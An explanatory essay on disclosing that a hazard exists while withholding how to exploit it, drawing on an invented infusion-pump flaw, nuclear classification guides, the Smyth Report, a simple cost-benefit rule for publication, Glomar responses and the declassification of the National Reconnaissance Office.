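# Disclosing That a Hazard Exists Without Disclosing How to Use It

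## What there is to tell about a hazard

Partial disclosure of a hazard means telling people that a danger is real, how serious it is and who is dealing with it, while withholding what someone would need to cause the harm. Governments do this with nuclear weapons, biologists with some experiments on pathogens, security researchers with software flaws, and AI companies with the dangerous abilities of their models. This is possible because a finding usually contains several separate facts, some far more dangerous than others.

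Suppose a security researcher examines an infusion pump, the bedside machine that delivers drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. She finds a flaw in how the pump receives wireless software updates that would let an outsider change the dose. Three hundred hospitals use 40,000 of these pumps. She seems to have to choose between publishing everything and saying nothing. Publishing everything would give a method to anyone who wants to hurt a patient. If she says nothing, the hospitals will keep using the pumps without knowing about the flaw, and the manufacturer will have little reason to fix it quickly.

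"Telling people" can mean anything from advising a hospital to switch off wireless updates to posting a working attack program, so the choice between telling and not telling is badly posed. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, object to the same framing in their own field, where debates tend to weigh the benefits of openness against those of secrecy. They argue that biological information does not divide neatly into safe and hazardous, and that the right degree of openness depends partly on who might use the information and what they could do with it. They call for more options between full publication and silence. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) set out a scale of such options in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Low-risk work goes ahead without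 restriction. At the next level, researchers publish their results without the hazardous parts, such as the methodology or sensitive datasets. Above that, they publish nothing and share the results only with selected people who need them. They abandon the research only at the top of the scale.

### Three layers

The facts in the pump researcher's finding fall into three groups.

| Layer | What it contains | Two sentences from the invented pump case |
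|---|---|---|
| Existence layer | That the hazard is real, what general kind it is, and how serious it is | "A flaw in this pump's wireless updates could let an outsider change a patient's dose. About 40,000 pumps in 300 hospitals have the flaw." |
| Management layer | Whether anyone is dealing with the hazard, who, and how far the work has got | "The manufacturer has confirmed the flaw and is testing a repair. Until the repair is ready, hospitals should switch off wireless updates." |
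| Operational layer | What a person would need to cause the harm or defeat the protection against it | "The pump's check on a new update fails in the following circumstances. The following program sends an update that passes the check." |

In the last row, the dangerous part is whatever would come after the word "following". The categories are harder to separate in practice than in a table, and governments write classification guides, which are long lists of statements marked open or secret, largely to settle where one category ends and the next begins.

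In a similar real case from 2015, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, alerted hospitals to weaknesses in Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump. The American Hospital Association (2015) reported that an unauthorized user could reach the pump through a hospital's network and change the dosage. The FDA knew of no patient harmed and no unauthorized access at a health care facility. It urged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible and to take certain steps to reduce the risk in the meantime. Hospira had stopped making and distributing the device. Hospitals could act on all of this information without learning how the access worked.

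### Who needs which layer

Patients and the staff who treat them need the existence layer and the part of the management layer that concerns their own safety. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (2023), an American health-industry body, observes that notices about device flaws have historically been very technical because their writers wrote for technology and security professionals, and that people in health care often lack the knowledge to translate them for patients. The FDA's *Best Practices for Communicating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities to Patients* (2021) recommends plain language, with the risk, its urgency and the action to take near the top. It also recommends acknowledging what is not yet known, for example by writing "no known exploits at this time" rather than "no exploits", since the means of detecting an attack may be poor.

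The same document ends with a mock warning about an invented "Brand X" insulin pump. The warning says that an unauthorized person nearby could connect to the pump wirelessly and make it deliver too much insulin or none. It lists the symptoms of both, tells patients to update the pump's software, and adds that the FDA has received no confirmed reports of such tampering. It doesn't explain how the connection works, which patients don't need to know. Even a careful warning can reveal a little, though. This one advises patients not to share the pump's serial number, which hints that the number could be useful to an attacker.

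The people who can repair the hazard need all three layers. In the pump case, these are the manufacturer's engineers, who cannot correct a check without knowing how it fails. Hospital technicians are also defenders, but to install the repair they need to know only which pumps have the flaw and when the new software will arrive. Some will also want to know what an attack looks like on their network, which is partly operational information.

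Overseers, meaning regulators, legislators and company boards, mostly need the existence and management layers, because their job is to judge whether the response is adequate. They also need a way to check that what they hear is true. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's survey of how true information can do harm, notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. When a manufacturer withholds the details of a flaw, for example, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is protecting patients or its share price.

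After the people who repair the fault, other researchers have the strongest legitimate claim to the operational details. They use the details to check whether the report is correct, look for the same fault in other products and develop defences. The details are hard to share safely through open publication, because anything that reaches all researchers also reaches everyone else.

Would-be attackers read the public notice too. How much they gain from it depends on their skill, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue about AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. Who falls in that zone depends on the kind of knowledge. Ready-made code is especially useful to less capable people, since more capable ones could rebuild it from the paper, while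 a strong scientific insight is most useful to highly capable people who had narrowly missed it themselves. A working attack program for the pump would therefore help many unskilled people, while the bare news that its update system has a flaw would help only the few most skilled attackers.

### When the existence layer is itself dangerous

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of the forms bear directly on whether one layer can be disclosed without the others.

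A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Disclosing that a hazard exists without disclosing how to use it works best for this kind of hazard. For example, a health ministry can announce that a pathogen is lethal and that laboratories are working on a vaccine without publishing any of the sequence, and the announcement would barely help a reader who wants to make the pathogen.

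With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to do harm, even though a careful discloser would think it safe to share without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs to work out the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in repeating it.

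The pump case is a small example of this problem. A skilled reader who sees the phrase "a flaw in this pump's wireless updates" knows which part of the machine to examine. The researcher could write only "a flaw in this pump", but then she could not advise hospitals to switch off wireless updates, since that advice would also reveal where the flaw is. Useful protective instructions often reveal some of the idea.

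An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger whose details are all already public. An adversary has to find the promising ways of doing harm among countless possibilities, and a warning narrows the search. Bostrom infers that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. Lewis and colleagues provide some historical support, tracing both Japan's biological weapons programme and al-Qaeda's to the concern their enemies had voiced.

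Silence is not automatically the remedy. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. One book is thin evidence for a general rule, and successful suppression would be hard to observe, but the example does show that withholding information can itself send a signal.

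### The argument for separating the layers, and its conditions

The main argument for partial disclosure is that the public gains mostly from the existence and management layers, while an attacker gains mostly from the operational layer. Where that holds, a discloser can withhold most of what an attacker needs and still give the public most of what it needs. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar aim for biology, which is to disclose information in the way that gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones.

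*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) offers a way to test the claim by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Swire uses the two answers to explain why open-source programmers favour publication and armies favour secrecy. He applies the test to whole disclosures, but it can also be applied to each layer separately. Disclosing that 40,000 pumps have a flaw helps defenders a good deal and most attackers slightly, whereas publishing the attack program helps attackers a good deal and is of no use to a ward nurse.

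Nuclear weapons are perhaps the clearest case. Basic knowledge of the bomb, such as the size of the explosion and the threat of radioactive fallout, helps people defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker. The knowledge needed for protection barely overlaps with the knowledge needed to build a weapon, so a government can publish the first and keep the second secret with little harm to civil defence.

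How much the public gains from a warning depends on whether people can act on it. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-keyed locks, which let one key open every door in a building, and showed how to derive the master key from an ordinary one. He said there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. A bare warning would have withheld the method, but it would also have left building owners with little more than an expensive choice.

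Even where a defence exists, the argument rests on three conditions, one of which is that the details are hard to work out from what is public. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and at first held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated and published a version, partly to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all wrongdoers, not only the most capable, and a barrier that two able students can cross may still stop many others. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous one to reveal. They add that this piece may be an innovation with broad applications rather than an experimental result, in which case leaving out the data would not protect it.

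The evidence on software suggests that withholding details of a flaw delays attacks more than it prevents them. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure brought attacks earlier in the life of a flaw but did not change their total volume. The effect was stronger in periods when more flaws came to light, perhaps because attackers exploit the times when defenders are busiest. A delay is still useful if, for example, 300 hospitals use it to install a repair.

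Withholding details also makes sense only if they are not already public. If they are, withholding them hinders defenders and barely slows attackers, although the attention hazard remains. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the chance that another group will publish soon anyway and ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise each group can excuse itself by pointing to the next.

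Finally, withholding the details works only if not too many defenders need them. Swire argues that disclosure helps defence most when there are many users, no way of reaching only the friendly ones, and no chain of command to put the defences in place. In 2013, for example, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. The claim that this hazard existed was wrong, or at least overstated, and withholding the details had made the error harder to find.

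Sharing the details privately with a larger group has limits. One of the experts Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even on a need-to-know basis. The invented pump is an easier case because one manufacturer can write the repair and the hospitals only have to install it. If the flaw were in a component that fifty manufacturers build into their devices, each would need the operational layer, and the researcher could hardly expect it to stay among them for long.

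## Sorting the information into layers

Splitting a finding into layers takes many small decisions. The officials who guard nuclear secrets make most of these decisions in advance and record them in classification guides. A reviewer compares a document with the guide's marked statements, so two reviewers in different laboratories should reach the same answer without debating each case.

### How officials make and use a guide

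The first step is to break the subject into statements small enough that each needs only one mark. Suppose the pump researcher's draft contains this sentence: "Because the pump does not properly check where an update comes from, an outsider could change the dose on 40,000 pumps." It claims that an outsider could change the dose, that 40,000 pumps have the problem, and that the fault lies in a particular check. The first two claims belong to the existence layer, and the third leads towards the operational layer. If she gave the whole sentence one mark, she would have to publish the third claim or withhold the other two.

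Next, someone with authority marks each statement. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) rewrote the American rules for nuclear secrets, 10 CFR part 1045. These rules concern Restricted Data, the legal category that covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. The director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether new information belongs in the category and puts the decision into the guides.

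Trained reviewers then apply the guides to documents. They may review only material in fields they know, and they repeat their training every two years. If the guides don't cover a passage, the reviewer has to pass the question upwards. Until it is settled, staff protect the document as at least Secret, the middle of the three levels.

A guide sorts individual pieces of information, but documents usually contain both open and secret ones. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), a catalogue of what the department and its predecessors have declassified, explains that declassifying one fact may free a large number of documents or almost none, because the department must still delete every other secret from a document before releasing it. Declassifying a fact also doesn't publicize it. According to the catalogue, for the most part only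 the classification officers who needed the news received it.

### The Smyth Report

The first guides grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. All of its technical information was secret from the start. In *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, a chapter of his study of American secrecy rules, Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification, because it revealed that a uranium bomb worked, and the bombing of Nagasaki as the second, because it revealed that plutonium worked too. The weapon's existence was now public, and the government had to decide how much more to disclose.

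General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, wanted a public account of the work, and the physicist Henry Smyth wrote it. Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, drew up three tests for what the account could include:

1. The information was important to a reasonable understanding of the whole project, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
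2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could deduce or guess it from what they knew together with the news that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on the production of bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. The group was to number 15, with no more than five senior scientists.

According to Quist, information had to meet at least one requirement under each test. But the rules as he reproduces them join the second and third tests with "or", which would have been looser. The report could then include a scientifically useful fact with no bearing on bombs even if no outsider could have guessed it. Under either version, Smyth left out everything about the construction of a bomb.

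The second test accounts for the idea hazard, because the news of success was itself a clue. The third roughly estimates how much effort it would take to discover a secret independently. If 15 people could find the fact in a year, withholding it would barely slow a hostile government. The threshold is crude, but two reviewers can argue about it in the same terms more easily than they can about a word like "sensitive".

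The report came out on August 11, 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, with President Truman's approval. In November, Groves asked Tolman for a policy on releasing the project's remaining information, and Tolman formed a committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer. The committee sorted the project's topics into three classes. It recommended immediate release for basic science with little bearing on weapons. Information useful to both science and weapons would be released later or sooner depending on how likely and how near a war seemed. Information with mainly military uses would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really fallen.

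The first guide, dated March 30, 1946, followed these recommendations. Two people checked each document: the director of the organisation that produced it and a scientist who knew the field. A senior reviewer settled disagreements. By the end of the year, the reviewers had declassified about 500 documents.

### "The fact that"

Many later decisions declassified a bare fact but kept the details secret. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has collected the titles of several dozen such decisions in *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions*, and many begin with "fact that" or "existence of". The table shows two of them alongside two examples from the department's own publications.

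| Subject | What officials opened | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion, 1955 | The fact of American interest in a fusion reactor, and the sites where work was under way | Everything else about the programme, until 1959 |
| Weapon safety | The fact that some weapons have safety features, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident | Detailed designs and specifications |
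| Nuclear bombs in Europe, 2011 | The fact that the United States deploys the B61 bomb to NATO | Specific weapon deployments |
| Adjustable explosive power, 2017 | The fact that a specified weapon has a "dial-a-yield" capability | Detailed designs and functional descriptions |

For the last three rows, the right-hand column comes from the general presumptions in part 1045, since a title alone does not show what an official withheld. Some titles cover plainly technical details, such as the thickness of a metal plating, so declassifying a fact while withholding the details is a common practice rather than a rule. One title from 2018 reads "Declassification of [DELETED]", apparently because even the name of what the department had declassified was too sensitive to release.

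The standing presumptions, which officials consult before they decide on anything new, are split the same way. *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?*, as in force in August 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, lists six areas that officials presume secret and 14 that they presume open. The open areas include the fact, time, location and yield range of American nuclear tests. A yield range, such as "less than 20 kilotons", is deliberately coarse so that people can judge the scale of an explosion without learning exactly how a particular design performed.

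Officials also presume that the "simple presence" of a material at a named department site is open, as is anything that relates solely to public health, worker safety or the environment. People who live near a plant can therefore learn that it holds plutonium. General descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are also presumed open, while details of the critical steps and components are presumed secret. An official may depart from any of these presumptions in a particular case.

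The lists have been stable. The 1997 version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information* has the same 14 open areas and six secret ones. The 2018 revision moved them to a new section, and a 2023 amendment updated an official's title. The 2018 revision did change the rules around the lists, requiring officials to consider whether information would help terrorists and ending their duty to justify departures from the presumptions and to publish an annual report. The department explained that it had received one request for the report since 1997.

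### Weighing benefit against damage

Some statements help both scientists and enemies, and presumptions cannot settle all of those cases. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the bomb programme in 1947, described the choice as a balance between the information's value to hostile interests and its value to the United States if it circulated. Quist argues in *Security Classification of Information* that officials should weigh all government secrets this way. He also thinks the word "balance" suggests more precision than they can achieve, because their estimates of benefit and damage are always uncertain and sometimes very uncertain.

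He borrows his remedy from the courts, where the required standard of proof rises with the seriousness of a mistake. Regardless of the benefits of release, he would keep information crucial to national security secret unless an official is certain beyond a reasonable doubt that releasing it would not help an adversary. Officials could release information that is very important but not crucial if the benefits outweigh the risks beyond a reasonable doubt, or merely "clearly" if it has major commercial or scientific uses. For information that is only important, the burden of proof shifts to those who favor secrecy. Officials should withhold it only if the risks outweigh the benefits, or, if it matters to a major public debate, only if the risks clearly outweigh the benefits.

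Quist adds some presumptions for cases in which the evidence is inconclusive. When it is unclear whether the balance favors secrecy or openness, the status quo should prevail, which means that nuclear information stays secret and most other information stays open. Without adequate proof that an adversary already has the information, officials should assume that it does not. He also proposes a minimum amount of damage to justify secrecy, equal to what the secret costs in storage, record-keeping and security clearances.

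The department's current criteria are more favorable to openness on one point, because they prohibit the director from classifying new nuclear information if significant doubt remains about the need to classify it.

Quist argues that officials weigh benefits anyway, so requiring them to do it explicitly would at least make them do it consistently. There is a reasonable objection based on experience. An earlier executive order required explicit weighing for some declassification decisions, and the government found that judges became more willing to second-guess officials on questions in which the judges admitted they had no expertise. The next order dropped the requirement. Quist's argument still seems stronger, because judges' lack of expertise is a reason for courts to defer to officials and hardly justifies officials ignoring benefits.

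### A rule for publishing one statement

Outside government, a discloser can put the weighing into a simple rule: publish a statement when its expected benefit exceeds the added probability of misuse times the loss, given what is already public. In symbols, publish when

B > Δp × L

where B is the expected benefit, Δp is the increase in the probability of misuse that the statement would cause, and L is the loss if the misuse happens. The last clause of the rule matters because Δp measures only what the statement adds. If a stranger has already posted the same fact online, Δp is small. It may not be zero, because confirmation from an expert tells an attacker that the stranger was right. Quist makes a similar point about the strictest nuclear standard, which probably permits release only when adversaries have the information and know that it is reliable.

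The pump can illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose that with no public notice there is a 5% chance of an attack before the repair is ready, and that an attack would seriously injure 200 patients. If the researcher publishes a warning, enough hospitals switch off wireless updates to reduce that number to 80. The benefit of the warning is 5% of the 120 patients spared, or 6 serious injuries avoided on average. Any additional attack the warning causes would happen after the hospitals had responded, so L is 80.

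She then considers two further disclosures, assuming the warning is already out. The first names the faulty check, which would help makers of other devices look for the same mistake, and she values it at 2 injuries avoided. The second is the attack program itself, which would help some researchers test defences. The manufacturer already has a copy, so she values publishing it at 1 injury avoided.

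| Statement | Benefit | Added chance of an attack (best guess) | Expected harm (best guess) | Expected harm if the chance is a tenth of the guess | Expected harm if it is ten times the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This pump's wireless updates have a flaw. Switch them off." | 6 | 0.5 percentage points | 0.4 | 0.04 | 4 |
| "The fault is in the check on where an update comes from." | 2 | 1 percentage point | 0.8 | 0.08 | 8 |
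| The working attack program | 1 | 40 percentage points | 32 | 3.2 | About 76, since a probability cannot exceed 100% |

A very rough guess at the added chance of an attack is good enough for both the warning and the program. She can publish the warning even if she has underestimated that chance by a factor of ten, because 4 is still less than 6, and she should withhold the program even if she has overestimated it by the same factor.

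Whether to publish the faulty check depends on her guess at the added probability. At her best guess, the benefit is 2 and the expected harm is 0.8, but at ten times that guess the expected harm is 8. Dividing the benefit by the loss gives the added probability at which benefit and expected harm are equal. For the check this is 2/80, or 2.5 percentage points, only two and a half times her best guess. For the warning it is 7.5 points, 15 times her best guess.

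This kind of uncertainty also shifts the average. Suppose she thinks 0.1, 1 and 10 percentage points are equally likely for the check. The average is 3.7 points, because the highest figure dominates. Since 3.7% of 80 is about 3 injuries, the expected harm now exceeds the benefit of 2, and under the rule she should withhold a statement she would have published based on her middle guess. The warning still passes easily, because its average expected harm is about 1.5 and its benefit is 6.

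Another reason to hold back the detail about the check is that she can still publish it later, but she cannot take it back once it is out. While she waits, makers of other devices may leave the same mistake in place, though she could reduce that risk by telling some of them privately.

The rule has limits. Nobody can measure Δp for an attack that has never happened, and measuring harm only in injuries leaves out a hospital's expenses and a manufacturer's reputation. Judging statements one at a time also misses what several of them reveal together, which is the problem of compilation. The rule is most useful for finding the few statements that deserve a long argument, and in the pump case one of the three statements does.

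### Why guides drift towards secrecy, and what review can do

Critics usually object that classification guides err towards secrecy. A reviewer who releases something harmful may face an inquiry, but hardly anyone outside will learn that a reviewer withheld a harmless fact. Gaps in a guide add to the problem. The Army at first applied the 1946 guide "rigidly" and refused to allow publication of anything that the guide did not specifically list as open. Quist reports that several of the project's scientists complained, because they had understood the guide as broad guidance that left the details to the judgement of expert reviewers. They won the argument fairly quickly. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended opening more than 1,000 of them, although people probably submit the documents they expect to pass.

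Part 1045 bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, to avoid embarrassment, or to delay the release of facts that bear solely on public health and safety. The department expects people with access to challenge any marking they think is wrong, and forbids retaliation against those who do. These protections depend on insiders noticing a bad decision and objecting to it.

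Scheduled review is a better answer because it doesn't wait for a complaint. The department must review all its guides that cover nuclear secrets at least once every five years and open whatever no longer meets the criteria. Tolman's committee had already explained that marks go out of date because reviewers gain experience, general knowledge and technology advance, and the international situation changes. Officials opened the whole fusion programme, for example, only four years after admitting that they were interested in it.

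The department's 2001 catalogue attributes a large number of declassifications in the 1990s to a single broad review of policy. This is evidence that reviews work, but it also supports the objection, because so many unnecessary secrets had built up before it.

A review can still become a formality when the same office marks the secrets and reviews them. A stronger version would let a secret lapse unless someone renews it. The Department of Energy recently defended that idea for its regulations, though not for its secrets. Its *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) would have given many rules an expiry date, including one five years ahead for part 1045, on the ground that a promise to review gives an agency too little incentive by itself. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the department withdrew the rule in July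 after critical comments, while an identical proposal remained pending. One commenter objected that rules could expire even if the department never held the consultations it had promised. Automatic expiry for a dangerous secret carries a similar risk, and Restricted Data never expires automatically.

### The finished table for the pump

The pump researcher can write her own one-page guide. Beside each statement, she puts a mark and the event that will make her reconsider it. She marks the faulty check as withheld for now, based on the arithmetic above. She also withholds the list of hospitals, because an attacker could use it to choose a target, and each hospital can tell its own patients.

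The complete table has to stay private because its withheld lines describe what she is withholding. Tolman's committee had the same worry and recommended that each reviewer receive only the part of the guide needed for their work. The public would see only the lines marked open.

| Layer | Statement (invented case) | Mark | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | This pump's wireless updates have a flaw. | Open | If the finding proves wrong |
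| Existence | An outsider could use the flaw to change a patient's dose. | Open | If the finding proves wrong |
| Existence | The flaw affects this model and these software versions. | Open | If tests find it in others |
| Existence | About 40,000 pumps in 300 hospitals have the flaw. | Open | As hospitals install the repair |
| Management | The manufacturer has confirmed the flaw and is testing a repair. | Open | When the repair is ready |
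| Management | Hospitals should switch off wireless updates until the repair is ready. | Open | When the repair is ready |
| Operational | These are the 300 hospitals that use the pump. | Withheld | When all of them have installed the repair |
| Operational | The fault is in the check on where an update comes from. | Withheld for now | When the repair is ready, or if someone else publishes it |
| Operational | The check fails in these circumstances. | Withheld | When most pumps have the repair |
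| Operational | This program sends an update that passes the check. | Withheld | When all pumps have the repair or are out of use |

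## Deciding whether to say that the hazard exists

Marking a statement as open permits its publication but does not settle who should hear it. The pump researcher could announce the flaw publicly, tell only the hospitals that use the pump, or tell only the manufacturer. If asked, she could also refuse to confirm or deny that the flaw exists.

One compromise is to tell only the people affected, which works best when there are few of them. Suppose each hospital independently has a 1% chance of leaking the news before the repair is ready. The chance that nobody leaks is about 90% with ten hospitals, but only about 5% (0.99^300) with 300. A private warning to 300 hospitals would therefore, at best, give them some time to prepare before the news gets out.

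Silence works only until someone asks a researcher directly about the flaw. The researcher must then lie, admit the flaw or decline to answer, and declining can amount to an admission. American government agencies have spent half a century working out how to decline without revealing the answer.

### The Glomar response

In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific, under the cover story that the ship would mine the ocean floor. The press revealed the operation early in 1975, and further reports described the CIA's efforts to stop publication. The journalist Harriet Phillippi requested the agency's records of those efforts under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

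An agency that wants to withhold records normally finds them, removes the protected parts and cites an exemption. This process confirms that the records exist, according to OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that helps resolve FOIA disputes. The CIA instead told Phillippi that the government's involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied". Such replies are now called Glomar responses.

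Phillippi sued. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit compared her position to that of someone requesting a document that read either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not", since the CIA was refusing to say whether it had any records.

Phillippi accepted that national security could sometimes justify such a refusal, but she objected that the lower court had approved this one by reading secret affidavits. The appeals court agreed with her. It required the CIA to explain its refusal publicly in as much detail as possible and to let her challenge the explanation before any court considered secret evidence. One judge dissented, arguing that the CIA would have to disclose secrets in order to protect them. His worry was reasonable, but without some public explanation, nobody outside the agency can tell whether a refusal is necessary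 or just convenient. The Carter administration abandoned this refusal in May 1977, after only about two years, according to the D.C. Circuit's later opinion in the case, *Phillippi v. C.I.A.*

### Why everyone must get the same answer

A refusal hides the answer only if the agency also refuses when it has nothing to hide. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986), guidance on requests for investigation files about named people, gives an example. An agency tells nine requesters that it has no records. The tenth asks about someone the agency has investigated, and the agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has records, so the requester knows that the file exists.

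Bayes' rule, which shows how new evidence should change a probability, gives the size of the leak. Let p be the probability that the file exists, as it seems to the requester before the reply. Suppose the agency always refuses when there is a file, and refuses with probability r when there isn't. After a refusal, the probability that the file exists is

p / (p + (1 − p) × r)

In the department's example, one request in ten concerns a real file, so p is 10%. If the agency refuses every request, r is 100% and the requester's estimate stays at 10%. After a refusal, the estimate rises to 18% if the agency refuses half of the requests for which it has no file, and to 53% if it refuses one in ten of them. If it refuses none of them, the requester can be certain after a refusal that the file exists.

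A denial can also be useful to an adversary. In the D.C. Circuit's *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (2025), a campaign group asked six agencies for records about the surveillance of 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. The National Security Agency argued that if it denied having intelligence on Persons A and B but refused to answer about Person C, adversaries would learn that A and B could communicate safely and that C was probably a target or in contact with one.

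The judges accepted all six refusals. They also held that an agency did not have to search its files before refusing, because it could never disclose what it found. The 1986 guidance did require a search in privacy cases, to check whether the person had died, the government had already confirmed the investigation, or the public interest outweighed the person's privacy.

Consistently refusing to confirm or deny hazards withholds good news from people who could safely hear it. A pump manufacturer that refused to discuss flaws in any of its models could not reassure the owners of sound pumps or tell the owners of flawed ones to switch off wireless updates. A Glomar response therefore suits secrets that the public can do little about, and it is a poor way to handle a hazard that people could protect themselves from.

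An agency can limit this drawback by saying in advance which subjects it will refuse to discuss. OGIS notes that the CIA lists ten subjects on which it will neither confirm nor deny that it has records. Agencies can also confirm what their open files contain while refusing to answer questions about the classified ones.

### How official acknowledgment ends the refusal

An agency can maintain a Glomar response after a leak, even a widely reported one, unless the requester shows that the agency itself has officially disclosed the same information. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) notes that the campaign group lost a case against the National Security Agency on this point, despite widespread news reports of the partnership it was asking about. The distinction matters because a press report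 leaves some doubt about whether a secret is real, which official confirmation removes.

The same article reports a case that had the opposite outcome. In 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about using drones to kill selected people. The CIA refused to say whether it had any, because an answer would reveal whether it had at least an "intelligence interest" in drone strikes. By the time the appeals court ruled, the CIA's own director had called the strikes "very precise" and "the only game in town", President Obama had discussed them in a live online interview, and his counterterrorism adviser had defended them in a speech.

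In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit inferred that the CIA had documents about drones, although none of the officials whose public statements it considered had said so. The CIA's director had vouched for the precision of drone strikes, which he could hardly have done without seeing a single document. The court declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". It also explained that the CIA is bound by the president's disclosures but not by those of an unrelated agency.

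The ruling applied only to the existence of the records, and the CIA could still argue that their contents were exempt. The judges described a range of ways to continue. An agency usually gives the court a public index describing the documents it is withholding. At the other extreme, it gives a "no number, no list" reply, admitting that it has some documents without giving their number, types or dates. This reply discloses only part of the existence layer, and the judges would allow it only in unusual circumstances.

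FOIA does not apply to a private manufacturer, but reporters and investors draw the same inferences as judges. If the pump company's chief executive told shareholders that engineers were making good progress on the update problem, a press officer could hardly refuse the next day to confirm that the problem existed. The company therefore has to choose its answer before anyone speaks, and everyone who speaks for it has to give that answer.

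### The National Reconnaissance Office

The United States kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) secret for 31 years, then deliberately disclosed it. The government had founded the agency in 1961 to coordinate the spy satellites of the CIA and the Air Force. *Out of the Black* (Richelson, 2008) traces what followed through declassified documents.

The Air Force's satellite work was not secret at first, and the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory for April 1961 listed the office in charge of it. But the Soviet Union had recently shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and President Kennedy and his advisers feared that Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites that the United States openly acknowledged. Acknowledging the satellites was itself dangerous in this case because it might force the Soviet Union to respond to something it could otherwise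 ignore.

The office became more widely known over the following decades. In 1973 a congressional report accidentally disclosed its name, and the *Washington Post* published a long article about it. For some years afterwards, the Defense Department's press office confirmed that the NRO existed when asked, but said nothing more. It later withdrew even that confirmation. President Carter acknowledged in 1978 that the United States photographed other countries from space, and memos from 1979 concluded that the NRO's name no longer met the test for classification, but the name stayed classified until 1992.

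One reason for the delay was the fear that a harmless first disclosure would eventually lead to damaging ones. The NRO's director in the early 1970s attributed this "slippery slope" fear to Richard Helms, then the head of the CIA.

By 1992 the government had promised civilian scientists more satellite images, and Richelson told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that this made it increasingly awkward to deny that the office existed. A review panel recommended disclosure in April, and officials spent the next five months preparing. They asked the State Department how foreign governments might react, decided exactly which facts to release, and planned how to handle the questions that would follow.

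The one-page announcement, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992), gave the NRO's mission, its chain of command, the names of its three most senior officials and an address. It added that officials had declassified nothing else about the office. They had considered releasing its internal structure and the fact that it ran satellites for intercepting signals, but had withheld both. Employees still had to conceal where they worked.

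Helms was right that more disclosures would follow. The NRO later released information about its organisation, its launches and its older satellites. But officials chose to make these releases, and Richelson reports no damage from them, though the government might well keep any damage to its intelligence work secret. The case shows that officials can admit that a secret programme exists and still protect its operations, provided they decide beforehand how much they will admit.

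### Can a bare warning do harm?

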